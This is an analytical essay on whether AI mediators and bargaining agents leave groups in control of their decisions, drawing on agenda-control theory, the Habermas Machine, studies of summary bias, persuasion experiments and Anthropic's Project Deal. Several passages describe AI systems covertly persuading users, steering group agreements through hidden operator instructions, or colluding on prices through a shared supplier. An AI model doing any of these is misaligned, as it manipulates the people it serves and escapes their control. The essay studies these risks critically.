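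The modern cases are harder to interpret. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Officials could in theory review any file, but they could hardly overcome the label it had given a family. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients and left them to prove that they owed nothing. Both cases show that a right of review can have very little effect. But neither system summarized opinions or drafted options, and much of the harm came from harsh rules that governments had chosen.

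In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, a lawyer submitted a brief containing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. He had not checked them, but the opposing lawyers looked for the cases and could not find them. They had more reason to check because they wanted to defeat the brief. A mediator is probably safer when at least one party has a strong interest in finding its mistakes.

Niu also uses data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024 to test a narrower claim, that fewer AI failures become public as governments put more of their services online. Niu measures failures with the AI Incident Database, which relies on press reports and similar public sources, and digitisation with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1. A rise of 0.1 on the index is associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the probability that a country has any recorded incident the following year.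 This estimate narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. An estimate from another method meets the threshold, but it uses only 48 observations from six countries.

Niu suggests that digitised governments may be quieter without being safer, since the rate of incidents per head did not clearly fall. Niu says this result applies to cases where an incident was recorded, but the estimate uses all 80 observations, including years with no incidents. Niu accepts that the data cannot rule out the simpler explanation that these governments had fewer failures. The index also does not measure whether an AI system stood between officials and their decisions, so the statistics add very little to the argument, which rests on the incentives and the history.

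Niu proposes four remedies. The system should record which documents it found and left out, and why. In high-stakes decisions, people should have to look at the evidence before they can approve a draft. Those who judge whether a system is safe should be independent of those who improve its scores. Each draft should come with a case against it. The forty owners would then receive a repair plan with the best objection to it and a list of rejected plans. Reading all this takes time, so the owners would lose some of the time savings that made the mediator attractive.

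### Choosing the order of the votes

Whoever controls the agenda can sometimes choose the winner of a vote without changing anyone's mind or miscounting the ballots, so a group that votes on several options may not be safer than an emperor with one draft in front of him.

Suppose three flat owners have money for one project. Ann ranks the lift first, then the roof, then the garden. Ben ranks the roof first, then the garden, then the lift. Cara ranks the garden first, then the lift, then the roof. Two of the three prefer the lift to the roof, two prefer the roof to the garden, and two prefer the garden to the lift. Every option loses to one of the others, so the result depends on the order of the votes.

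| First vote | Second vote | Winner if owners take each vote at face value | Winner if owners look ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roof or garden | Winner against lift | Lift | Garden |
| Garden or lift | Winner against roof | Roof | Lift |
| Lift or roof | Winner against garden | Garden | Roof |

The last column shows that looking ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the first vote is between the roof and the garden. Owners who look ahead can see that the roof would then lose to the lift, while the garden would beat the lift. Their first vote is therefore a choice between the lift and the garden, and they choose the garden. But a chair who wants the lift can still get it by bringing in the roof last, as long as she knows that the owners look ahead.

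In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that, when there are many possible policies, a chair can lead short-sighted voters to almost any result. Later work suggested that voters who look ahead can limit her power if she must fix the whole sequence of proposals in advance. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, letting the chair choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. They found that in a wide range of settings she gets her favourite policy, whatever policy the group starts with and however sophisticated the voters are.

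In one of their examples, three voters and a chair have four policies to choose from and three rounds of voting. All three voters prefer the policy they start with to the one they end up with. They can foresee this outcome, but a majority still passes the chair's first proposal, because rejecting it would lead to a final policy that two of the three like even less. The same thing happens in each round. The voters would do better if they could all promise to reject every proposal, but they have no way to enforce such a promise.

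The result holds only if, for every policy except the chair's favourite, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer. This is almost always true when policies differ along three or more dimensions, or when the chair can offer side payments and no single voter has a veto. The result also requires a deadline, because the chair loses much of her power if the group can reconsider its decision indefinitely.

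An AI mediator that drafts a plan, collects reactions and drafts again is closer to this model than a human chair with a printed agenda is. The model assumes that the chair knows what every voter wants. Human chairs usually don't, but a mediator may, because it can ask them. The chair in the model also has a favourite policy, while Forethought's proposed facilitator, which revises its draft until it has as much support as possible, isn't supposed to have one. The theorem becomes a worry if training or the operator has given the facilitator a favourite anyway.

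Experiments support the basic idea. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), Charles Plott and Michael Levine reported that in some circumstances a person could control a group's decision through the agenda alone. A follow-up, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), cautioned that the effect was clear when committee members could hardly talk to each other, but that nobody yet knew whether it extended much beyond those conditions. A mediator that interviews each member privately could recreate them, unless the members also talk among themselves.

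### Take it or leave it

Whoever sets an agenda can have power even when it contains only one proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies officials who want to spend as much as possible and need voters to approve their budget. Voters can only accept the proposal or reject it and get whatever the law provides instead.

Suppose a management company proposes the repair budget for a block of flats, and the building gets no repairs if the owners vote no. The median owner wants to spend £10,000, with as many owners wanting to spend more as wanting to spend less. She minds overspending as much as underspending. If the company proposes £19,900, that is £9,900 more than she wants, but no repairs would be £10,000 less, so she votes yes. Everyone who wants a bigger budget than she does also votes yes, and the proposal passes.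 The company can therefore get a budget approved that is almost twice what the median owner wants.

The company's power depends on how bad the alternative is. If a no vote left the building with £6,000, the company could get only about £14,000, and if it left £10,000, the company could get no increase. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters may be better off when officials can raise some tax without asking them, because the threat of having no service disappears. In another of their examples, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a new one the department can get approved, until the new bridge is so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one.

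School budgets in Oregon provided a test of the setter model. Before 1987, if voters rejected a school district's budget, the district often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, found that this sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse. The model is very simple, though, and Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, acknowledged that it places "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics.

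The model is a problem for the optimistic view, because the groups that most need a mediator have failed to organise on their own and often have the worst alternatives. A mediator could offer the thirty dissatisfied owners something only slightly better than their present manager and still win their approval. Most of the remaining benefit could then go to whoever shaped the offer.

But the proposer's power also depends on having no rivals. If any owner could put £10,000 on the ballot, it would beat £19,900. Writing a competing budget used to take expertise and several evenings, but AI can make it much easier. A mediator could therefore weaken agenda control by accepting rival proposals from the owners' own AI systems, though it would preserve the proposer's monopoly if it only let owners approve a single draft.

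### A hub that people have to work around

People may lose influence to a coordinating system even if they never approve anything. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They count an AI system as an actor if others have to plan around its operations and respond to its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass it. They do not claim that such systems are conscious or should have legal rights.

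Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call some of these systems coordination hubs. Navigation software, for example, redirects millions of vehicles, and a driver who switches it off still meets the traffic it has sent down her road. A market also coordinates people, but they argue that a market has no single point at which anyone decides, whereas an AI system has an identifiable algorithm and produces particular outputs that people can contest.

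A widely used mediator could become a hub in the same way. If the delivery companies, the council and most of the neighbours coordinated through it, a resident who refused to take part would still live with the results. Her right to opt out might protect her privacy, but it would give her little influence over her street. Organisations also redesign their procedures around such systems, which makes the systems harder to remove.

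This argument is a better explanation of how a system can become important than of who controls it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues list the checks that each kind of actor has on AI. People can refuse to adopt a system, steer it with prompts or try to trick it. Companies can own it, choose its training data and limit its capabilities, and governments can ban it. Companies have much more direct power than users on this list, so describing the AI system as the actor may draw attention away from its operator.

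One of their own examples also suggests that control passes to the operator. In 2020 the UK government used an algorithm to assign grades to students whose exams it had cancelled, and the algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. No student could bypass it. After a public outcry, the government scrapped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments. The students regained some influence by pressuring the operator.

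### Who would end up with control

If a group loses control, the system's own dispositions, its operator, or people with better agents may determine the result instead. Several of these may shape the result at once, but each calls for a different remedy.

A system's dispositions, the tendencies it acquires in training, may differ from what anybody intended. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare instructing an AI agent to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. They write that although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A mediator might favour cautious compromises, or members who write well, without anyone having chosen this. The outcome would then depend less on what the group's members wanted, even though nobody had taken control from them.

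A small bias can matter if many groups use the same mediator. Hadfield and Koh make this point about AI shopping agents. In a large market, the agents' random, unrelated mistakes cancel out and prices still reflect what people want, but prices may no longer do so if the agents all lean towards certain marketplaces. Similarly, a mediator's slight bias towards cautious plans would hardly matter in one residents' meeting, but across a million meetings it could produce a far more cautious society than people would have chosen.

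The operator can shape a mediator deliberately. Hadfield and Koh note that developers usually give an AI system instructions that its users never see. A short instruction to favour a certain supplier, or to present the cheapest option last, could change the results for every group that uses the system. They also warn that a company selling agents to competing firms could supply ones that are good at keeping prices high. The firms would then collude through their supplier without meeting.

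A few companies could hold this kind of power over a great many people. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues note in *Agentic Inequality* (2025) that only a few large technology firms can afford to train the model behind an agent. Other businesses can build agents on those firms' models but then depend on the firms' terms. Some developers release models that anyone can download and modify, though running them well takes computing power and expertise that few residents' associations have.

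If two neighbours' agents bargain with each other, the same company may be running both. This concentration does not mean that any of these firms steers its customers against their interests.

Competition may not keep such companies in check. Hadfield and Koh argue that AI weakens some of the forces that stop firms from growing, because agents can share information almost instantly and the data they produce can improve every other copy. Sharp and colleagues argue that an agent is useful only if it can reach other companies' software and databases, which gives banks, cloud providers and large platforms the power to favour some agents and shut out others. Open standards would weaken that power.

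Sharp and colleagues mainly worry that people with better agents could gain control at the expense of everyone else. They distinguish between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. These advantages can multiply. A property company might send a thousand excellent agents to search for deals, test arguments and flood a public consultation with comments, while a tenant has one basic agent with a monthly limit. Even if both used the same honest mediator, the company would still get more of what it wanted. People with identical agents may also get different results, because some are better at giving instructions.

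Sharp and colleagues also make a good case that agents could reduce inequality. Wealthy people already have lawyers, accountants and assistants, so a cheap agent that fills in forms and claims benefits may help poor people more. Agents could compare prices and spot deceptive sales tactics for every customer, and a campaign group without staff could draft its own policy proposals. If extra capability makes less and less difference to ordinary tasks, and the cost of running AI keeps falling, most people could soon have an agent that is good enough for those tasks.

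Which effect is stronger probably depends on the task. A claimant who needs a benefits form filled in correctly loses nothing if another claimant has a better agent. In bargaining over a fixed sum, one side's gain is the other's loss, so an agent that is good enough today may be inadequate once the other side upgrades. Much of the evidence that AI helps weaker workers catch up comes from people using it as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues caution that this benefit may not carry over to agents that work independently.

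One of their suggestions is "universal basic agency", a guaranteed minimum of AI help for every citizen. The state could run a public agent or subsidise private ones. But a single official provider could lock citizens in, so a policy that narrows the gap between users could also strengthen the operator. A legal duty on each agent to act only in its user's interests would help, if a court or regulator could tell when an agent had broken it.

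### The comparison with human intermediaries

Defenders of AI mediation can reply that groups have always relied on intermediaries to write the agenda, take the minutes and draft the motion. The managing company in the block of flats already proposes the budget and chooses which repairs to mention. If an AI mediator takes over this work, the control it gains may come from the company rather than the owners.

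There is good evidence that human intermediaries have this kind of power. Ali and colleagues cite research showing that the chairs of US congressional committees have disproportionate influence over policy, and that interest groups give more money to legislators with procedural powers. Aghion and Tirole describe shareholders who have little control over their board, boards that executives may dominate, and executives who approve whatever their divisions propose. They add that a country's president really controls only a few of the decisions that the executive branch makes.

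People do not necessarily punish a chair who uses control of the agenda for her own benefit, and she can remain fairly popular. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had laboratory committees vote on a series of proposals whose order a chair could choose. Chairs arranged the agenda in their own favour, but the other members punished them only weakly, partly because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

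This reply means that sceptics have to show that the group has less control under the mediator than it would have under the person or body the mediator replaces. Showing that the mediator influences the result is not enough, since any chair does that too. For the thirty dissatisfied owners, the mediator would replace a managing company that the landlord chose and that they cannot easily dismiss. Even a rather biased mediator could give them more control, if it responded to their wishes more than the company does. A housing cooperative that already debates its own proposals has much more control to lose.

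Some differences between an AI mediator and a human chair favour the mediator. An auditor can give the mediator the same opinions in a different order, or change what the members want, and see whether the draft changes. Nobody can rerun last year's residents' meeting that way. The mediator can also keep a complete record of the options it rejected. Both advantages depend on the operator giving the auditor access.

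Other differences favour the human chair. She has to live with her neighbours, who can question her in the corridor and will remember if she misled them. She has limited time, knows only some of what they want, and runs only one building. If an operator changes a widely used mediator, the drafts may shift in thousands of buildings on the same day, and the owners in each building will see only their own drafts.

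## Does the mediator decide what the group says?

Researchers have most directly studied who shapes a group's agreement by looking at deliberation tools, which condense many people's opinions into one text. If the text would have changed had the members written something else, the tool has mostly saved them work. If it would have stayed much the same, the mediator or its operator has in effect written the group's opinion.

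### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-studied tool is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching mutual understanding. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues reported experiments with it in *Science* in 2024. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the design and reassesses it.

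A group of up to five people considers a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member writes a short paragraph giving her position and reasons, and the members never talk to each other. One language model drafts candidate statements, for example 32, meant to express common ground. A second model predicts from each member's paragraph how much she would agree with each draft. The system turns these predictions into rankings and combines them using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the draft that beats every other draft head to head, if there is one.

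By this point the system has run an election among the statements without any member voting. The members see some of the statements only after this, and then rank them themselves. They criticise the winning statement, and the system uses their criticisms to draft a revision. The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

| Step | Who performs it |
| --- | --- |
| Write an opinion | Each member |
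| Draft the candidate statements | The first model |
| Rank every candidate as each member would | The second model |
| Combine the predicted rankings and choose what the members see | The voting rule |
| Rank the statements on view | Each member |
| Criticise the winning statement | Each member |
| Draft revised statements and filter them in the same way | Both models and the voting rule |
| Rank the revisions, then choose between the old winner and the new one | Each member |

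Suppose five flat owners are arguing about repairs, and the drafts include three statements: mend the lift first, mend the roof first, or let a surveyor decide. Three owners prefer the lift, then the surveyor, then the roof. The other two prefer the roof, then the surveyor, then the lift. The lift statement beats each of the others by three votes to two.

Suppose the second model wrongly predicts that one of the lift's supporters would put the surveyor first. The surveyor statement then beats each of the others by three votes to two, so one wrong prediction has changed the winner. The owners can correct the error with their own votes if they see both leading statements. If they see only the winner, they can still criticise it, but they have to think of the alternative themselves.

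When the researchers tested the system with parts removed, they found that the simulated election did the most to produce statements that groups liked. A fairly small, old model made the predictions better than a large general-purpose one because the researchers had trained it on participants' rankings. The quality of the result therefore depends heavily on a step that members don't perform, and on whose rankings the developers collected.

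### The 2024 experiments

The 2024 experiments compared the system's statements with ones that human mediators wrote for the same groups. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports that more than 5,700 people took part and that just over 56% preferred the AI statements. The system took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. Statements revised to take account of members' criticisms won more approval than the first versions, even after the researchers allowed for the extra time and effort people had put in.

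A 56% preference is modest, and approval is weak evidence of control in any case. The study's findings on minorities are more useful because they concern what the statements contained. The researchers converted the opinions and statements into numerical representations of their meaning and measured how far each statement leaned towards the majority or the minority. The first statements weighted the two sides roughly in proportion to their numbers. After the round of criticism, the statements gave the minority more weight than its share of the group.

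This suggests that the statements followed what members wrote, as collective control requires. It also shows that the system gave dissenters extra weight, a choice the group never discussed. Some groups would welcome this, particularly when a decision would hurt the dissenters badly, but others would think that three owners should outweigh two.

Groups were also less divided after the procedure than before it, so some members had changed their minds. The researchers found no statistical relationship between bias in the statements and the direction in which members' views moved. In surveys afterwards, participants mostly felt that they had affected the result, and they almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These results come from small groups of paid volunteers with nothing at stake. Tessler and colleagues ask whether people would still take part in good faith if the outcome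 mattered politically.

### What the 2026 reassessment concedes

According to Tessler and colleagues, nothing in the 2024 system ensured that the candidate statements represented the range of opinion in the group. The system only prevented the first model from proposing the exact same statement twice. This gives the model a form of agenda control. If all 32 drafts recommend calling a surveyor, even a fair voting rule can only pick the best-worded version of that recommendation.

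The predictions may also be less accurate for some people, because language models can misjudge the preferences of those who write in non-standard English or express themselves poorly. If the model misreads a member's views, that member's vote is in effect recorded wrongly. The developers trained the system on 2,110 people from a British online research panel that included few people over 65. The system performed equally well with a sample that matched the UK population, but Tessler and colleagues want separate tests for particular groups.

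Somebody also has to choose the voting rule. An earlier version of the system tried several ways of combining opinions, from weighting everyone's satisfaction equally to counting only the satisfaction of the least satisfied member. These rules can produce different statements from the same opinions. Tessler and colleagues consider it an advantage that the rule is a separate part that people can see and change. They are right, but this helps a group only if the operator lets the group choose the rule.

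The problems grow with the size of the group. Five members can read each other's paragraphs and judge whether a statement is fair. With 1,000 opinions, nobody can easily tell whether the system has invented some of them. A system that seeks the approval of so many people may also produce short, bland statements. The statements were informative in experiments with small groups, but Tessler and colleagues warn that this may not hold for larger ones. That is a problem for the claim that AI mediation restores collective control, because large groups most need help with coordination.

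### What summaries leave out

Many tools for large groups are simpler than the Habermas Machine. A language model reads participants' opinions and writes a report, and the participants never vote on it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measures how well such reports cover individual views, using a dataset called DeliberationBank.

The researchers collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each of ten questions, including ones about tariffs, tipping and refugees. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own view and then rated a summary on a five-point scale. They judged how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers trained a small model on most of these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion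 would score a given summary. They then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

Software flagged the opinions with the most unusual content as minority opinions. Across the ten questions, these scored about 0.036 lower for representation than the rest, on a scale from 0 to 1. That gap was 34 times as large as the gap for randomly chosen groups, which was about 0.001.

The ratio makes the gap look larger than it is because it divides by the gap for a randomly chosen group, which should be close to zero. Almost any real difference would produce a large ratio. The comparison is good evidence that the gap is not due to chance, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the gap matters. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the scorer's scale, so the gap of 0.036 is a little under a third of a point. That is small, but it is about half the difference between the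 best and worst models' overall scores, which were 0.622 and 0.550. The gap was similar for all 18 models, so a group could not have avoided it by choosing a better one. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

The scorer is itself an imperfect model. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with people's ratings, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The best general-purpose language model reached only about 0.20. The scorer may also give unusual opinions low marks partly because its training data contained few like them, in which case some of the gap would be measurement error.

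"Minority" is also a slightly misleading word here. On tariffs, the software flagged people whose arguments were unusual among those on the same side. One flagged respondent liked tariffs because they restart conversations about race. On the question of how AI had changed people's lives, another said that it helped with fermenting kombucha, which a conscientious human secretary might well leave out. The researchers also asked people whether they thought their opinion differed from most Americans'. Those who said yes were mostly not the people the software had flagged, but their views were also less well represented, by up to 0.08 on tariffs.

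*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found larger distortions in summaries of real politicians' speeches. The researchers had five language models summarise 50 European Parliament debates. They then had another model reconstruct what each speaker had said, using only the summary, and compared the result with the original speech. A speaker whom the summary ignored or misquoted would score badly, even if the summary covered the debate well overall.

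Speakers in the middle of a debate were represented worst. Two smaller models often left them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias against them. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference. The bias fell when the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the speaker's position and proposals, and then combined the summaries.

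Working in stages did not remove the other biases. The summaries still represented speakers of less common languages less accurately, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official English translations, though the measure of accuracy is itself less reliable for those languages. Most of the models covered left-of-centre parties more fully, mainly because the summaries left out more of what the other parties had said. With one small model, this political bias became visible only after the researchers had reduced the bias related to speaking order, because the model had previously left out too many speakers from every party for any difference between parties to show.

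The order of contributions doesn't always matter. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports no consistent effect of order when two models summarised up to 1,000 short comments. Speeches are longer than these comments, and the parliamentary study also required the summary to attribute statements to speakers. An operator would therefore have to test a mediator on the kind of material it will handle.

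### Could a mediator change members' minds?

A mediator could also change members' opinions and then summarize them accurately. The test of collective control would not detect this, and a mediator that interviews members privately would have the opportunity to do it.

Current AI systems are certainly persuasive enough. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with several kinds of human persuader in almost 19,000 conversations. Champion debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours, moved people's views on British policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The AI systems moved people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by just under 7p, and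 an AI system increased it by 21p.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and replied almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. A group that wants a mediator to collect opinions without changing them could therefore limit how much the mediator writes.

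When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for a mediator than for an election campaign, because a group may vote on its statement minutes after the conversation.

Covert persuasion looks much weaker. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Among forty flat owners, a 21-point shift would mean about eight people changing sides, while a one-point shift would mean fewer than one.

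Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open persuasion probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects in studies have not appeared in the real world. But people go to a mediator to discuss the subject itself, whereas the chatbot in the stealth experiment could try to persuade users only if the subject came up. The stealth result may therefore understate the risk from a mediator, although nobody has run the same experiment with one.

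Warning people about an AI system's influence may not protect them from it. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that conversations with AI systems reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about the same amount whether or not researchers told them beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them. Those conversations relied on evidence, and an AI system that could not use evidence was much less persuasive. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study closer to a mediator's work, in which 2,500 people consulted a deliberately biased AI system while writing about issues such as the death penalty. Their views moved towards the system's, and warnings before or after the task did not reduce the effect.

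An operator who wants a particular result can leave an option out of the drafts, which is easier than persuading people. The persuasion experiments do not measure this.

When several parties compete to persuade a group, the supplier of the AI systems may gain the most. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to a company's models, the company could give some parties an advantage by deciding which positions the models will produce arguments for. They also see a possible benefit for small charities and campaigners, who could afford skilled advocacy for the first time.

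### What governments have done with AI summaries

Governments already use language models to read consultation responses. In October 2025 Canada's innovation ministry ran a 30-day consultation on a new national AI strategy. The ministry received more than 11,000 submissions, with about 64,600 responses to its 26 questions, and used four language models to help sort them into themes. Officials published the findings in early 2026 to inform the strategy.

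BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* found it hard to tell how the ministry had reached its findings. The ministry said that staff had reviewed the work at several stages and that the system had categorised at least 90% of responses successfully, but it did not explain how it had judged success. Its report said respondents strongly emphasised the need for AI talent but gave no count. Many of the conclusions also matched what the prime minister and the AI minister had advocated before the consultation. The public may have agreed with them, but outsiders would find that difficult to know without counts.

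The ministry also summarised 32 papers from a committee of experts, and this time it published the originals, so outsiders could check the summary. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the two and concluded that the official summary had consistently softened the advice. The experts had warned that Canada was failing to turn research into successful companies, and some blamed slow government decisions. Geist found that the summary instead presented balanced priorities with few trade-offs. He used his own AI summaries to make the comparison, and it can't show whether the models or the officials softened the advice.

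British departments have been more open about the checking. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* describes a tool that finds themes in the responses. Staff review and correct the themes, and several language models then assign each response to themes by majority vote. An Alan Turing Institute report on the tool found that these assignments were systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. The department has used the tool on responses about its national transport strategy and the rules for booking driving tests.

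Another British tool, Consult, sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, by the government's figures, the software cost £240 and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. They could have checked the themes and a sample of the sorting, which would catch a bad category but could easily miss an unusual and important response. The article also raises the opposite danger, that people will use AI to flood consultations with objections.

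Officials also have to choose how the software will analyze the documents. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes research by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who tried four methods on the same 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for choosing between them. Someone has to weigh speed and cost against depth and oversight, and that choice affects the evidence a government acts on.

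Even a perfect summary would give the public little control if officials could ignore it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much power a public process has. At the first level above no power, an authority asks for views when it likes, on a question it chooses, and interprets the answers as it wishes. One level up, the process produces a specific decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure set in advance. At the next level, the decision is binding. All these consultations belong near the bottom of the scale. They show that AI can help officials hear from many more people, but there is very little evidence on whether different responses would have led to different policies.

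A faithful summary could still make the public harder to ignore, since officials would have to reject a clear finding openly. An unfaithful one makes the public easier to ignore, because it lets a government claim support it doesn't have. An inaccurate summary would also matter more with each step up the scale, so Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving binding power to a process that is not yet good enough for it.

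### Should a mediator aim for agreement?

Some critics object to the Habermas Machine's goal, however accurately the system reflects opinions. Volpe makes the fullest objection in a 2025 critique, which Zaghouani summarises. Volpe argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views through discussion. According to Volpe, Habermas thought people need a kind of consensus before they can have a proper discussion, and did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus.

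This disagreement has practical consequences. Suppose the flat owners all endorse a statement that the building needs responsible, affordable maintenance. The statement doesn't help anyone choose between the lift and the roof, so the managing company will choose. A vague consensus can therefore pass control to whoever carries it out, even when every member sincerely approves of the wording.

Tessler and colleagues offer a partial answer to Volpe's objection. Their definition of common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another, which gives the group an agenda for its next discussion. They also intend the system's statements as proposals for people to criticise or reject, not as binding policy. This would answer much of the objection if a system rewarded clear statements of disagreement. But a system that selects statements for predicted approval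 will reward them only if members like being told that they disagree.

Zaghouani proposes changing the mediator's goal. The system would score each draft for its coverage of minority views and important criticisms as well as for likely approval, and participants would help decide how much each should count. Every draft would have to mention at least one unresolved conflict, and members could challenge passages that misrepresented them. To check whether a contribution had influenced a passage, the system would regenerate the passage without it. This is close to a direct test of control, but so far it is only a design, and no experiment has shown that it works.

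Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* asks for similar safeguards in government, including a way to trace a summary back to the evidence and a clear connection between what officials hear and what they decide. The second safeguard would be the hardest to add to Canada's consultation, and better software would not provide it.

Tessler and colleagues suggest letting members see and correct the system's predictions. In the repairs example, the owner whose preference the second model predicted wrongly would see that it had put the surveyor first for her, and could change this before the count. The system could also ask her when it was unsure of her view. This would give members back part of a step the system now performs for them, and would take little effort in a group of five. It would not help with an option that no draft contains. Members could also use the corrections tactically,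 for example by ranking a popular rival last to stop it from winning. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on people being sincere, and that some may learn to manipulate it.

For large groups, they propose merging opinions in stages. With a thousand residents, the system would write a statement for each of 100 virtual tables of ten, combine these into ten cluster statements, and then combine those into a final statement. This would produce 111 statements instead of one, but a resident would need to check only three: her table's, her cluster's and the final one. She could compare her table's statement with the other nine members' opinions in an evening.

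The parliamentary study gives this idea some support because working in stages reduced the bias against speakers in the middle. But it also suggests that if the same model writes all 111 statements, a political or linguistic bias will be present at every stage, and the people at any one table may not be able to see it.

The seating plan would also affect the result. If the statement followed the majority at each stage, a view could win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 people out of 1,000. Spread evenly, the same 216 people would have about two seats at each table and would lose at every table. The Habermas Machine takes more account of minorities than a simple majority vote, so the real effect should be smaller, but whoever assigned the seats would still have some power over the result. Drawing the seats by lot in public would remove most of that power,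 and residents could check the draw without knowing anything about language models.

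## Do people steer the agents that bargain for them?

A resident who doubts a group's statement can compare it with what she wrote, but she has less evidence for checking an agent that bargains out of her sight, often against another agent. She steers the agent if the deal would have been different had she wanted something different. Researchers have started to test this with real belongings, simulated users and invented markets. So far, people seem to steer their agents best when they name prices or stay involved, and worst when an agent speaks for them from memory.

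### An office market with no people in it

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that the AI company ran among staff at its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, its AI model, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person then got an agent that worked from these answers and had $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, the office messaging system. Once trading had begun, nobody could step in, and no agent asked its user for approval.

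The company ran four copies of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, and people handed over the goods afterwards. Participants did not learn which market was real until they had answered a survey. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

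Agents running Opus, the better model, got better prices than agents running Haiku. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets, an Opus agent on average sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent did and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the $12 median price. In one market an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, and in another a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that these averages may overstate the effect if Opus agents also found better opportunities to trade. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* summarises a separate study that also found large differences in skill between AI negotiators.

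People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. With the results of all four markets in front of them, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

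Some of the 11 may have chosen sensibly, because the bundles contained different goods and a person might gladly pay a few dollars more for a lamp she likes better. The fairness ratings are more worrying, because they concerned individual deals and did not reflect an average loss of two or three dollars.

The operator's random assignment of models therefore changed what people paid, although they did not know which model they had. Krier's assurance that residents could switch providers is weaker if they can't tell when an agent has served them badly.

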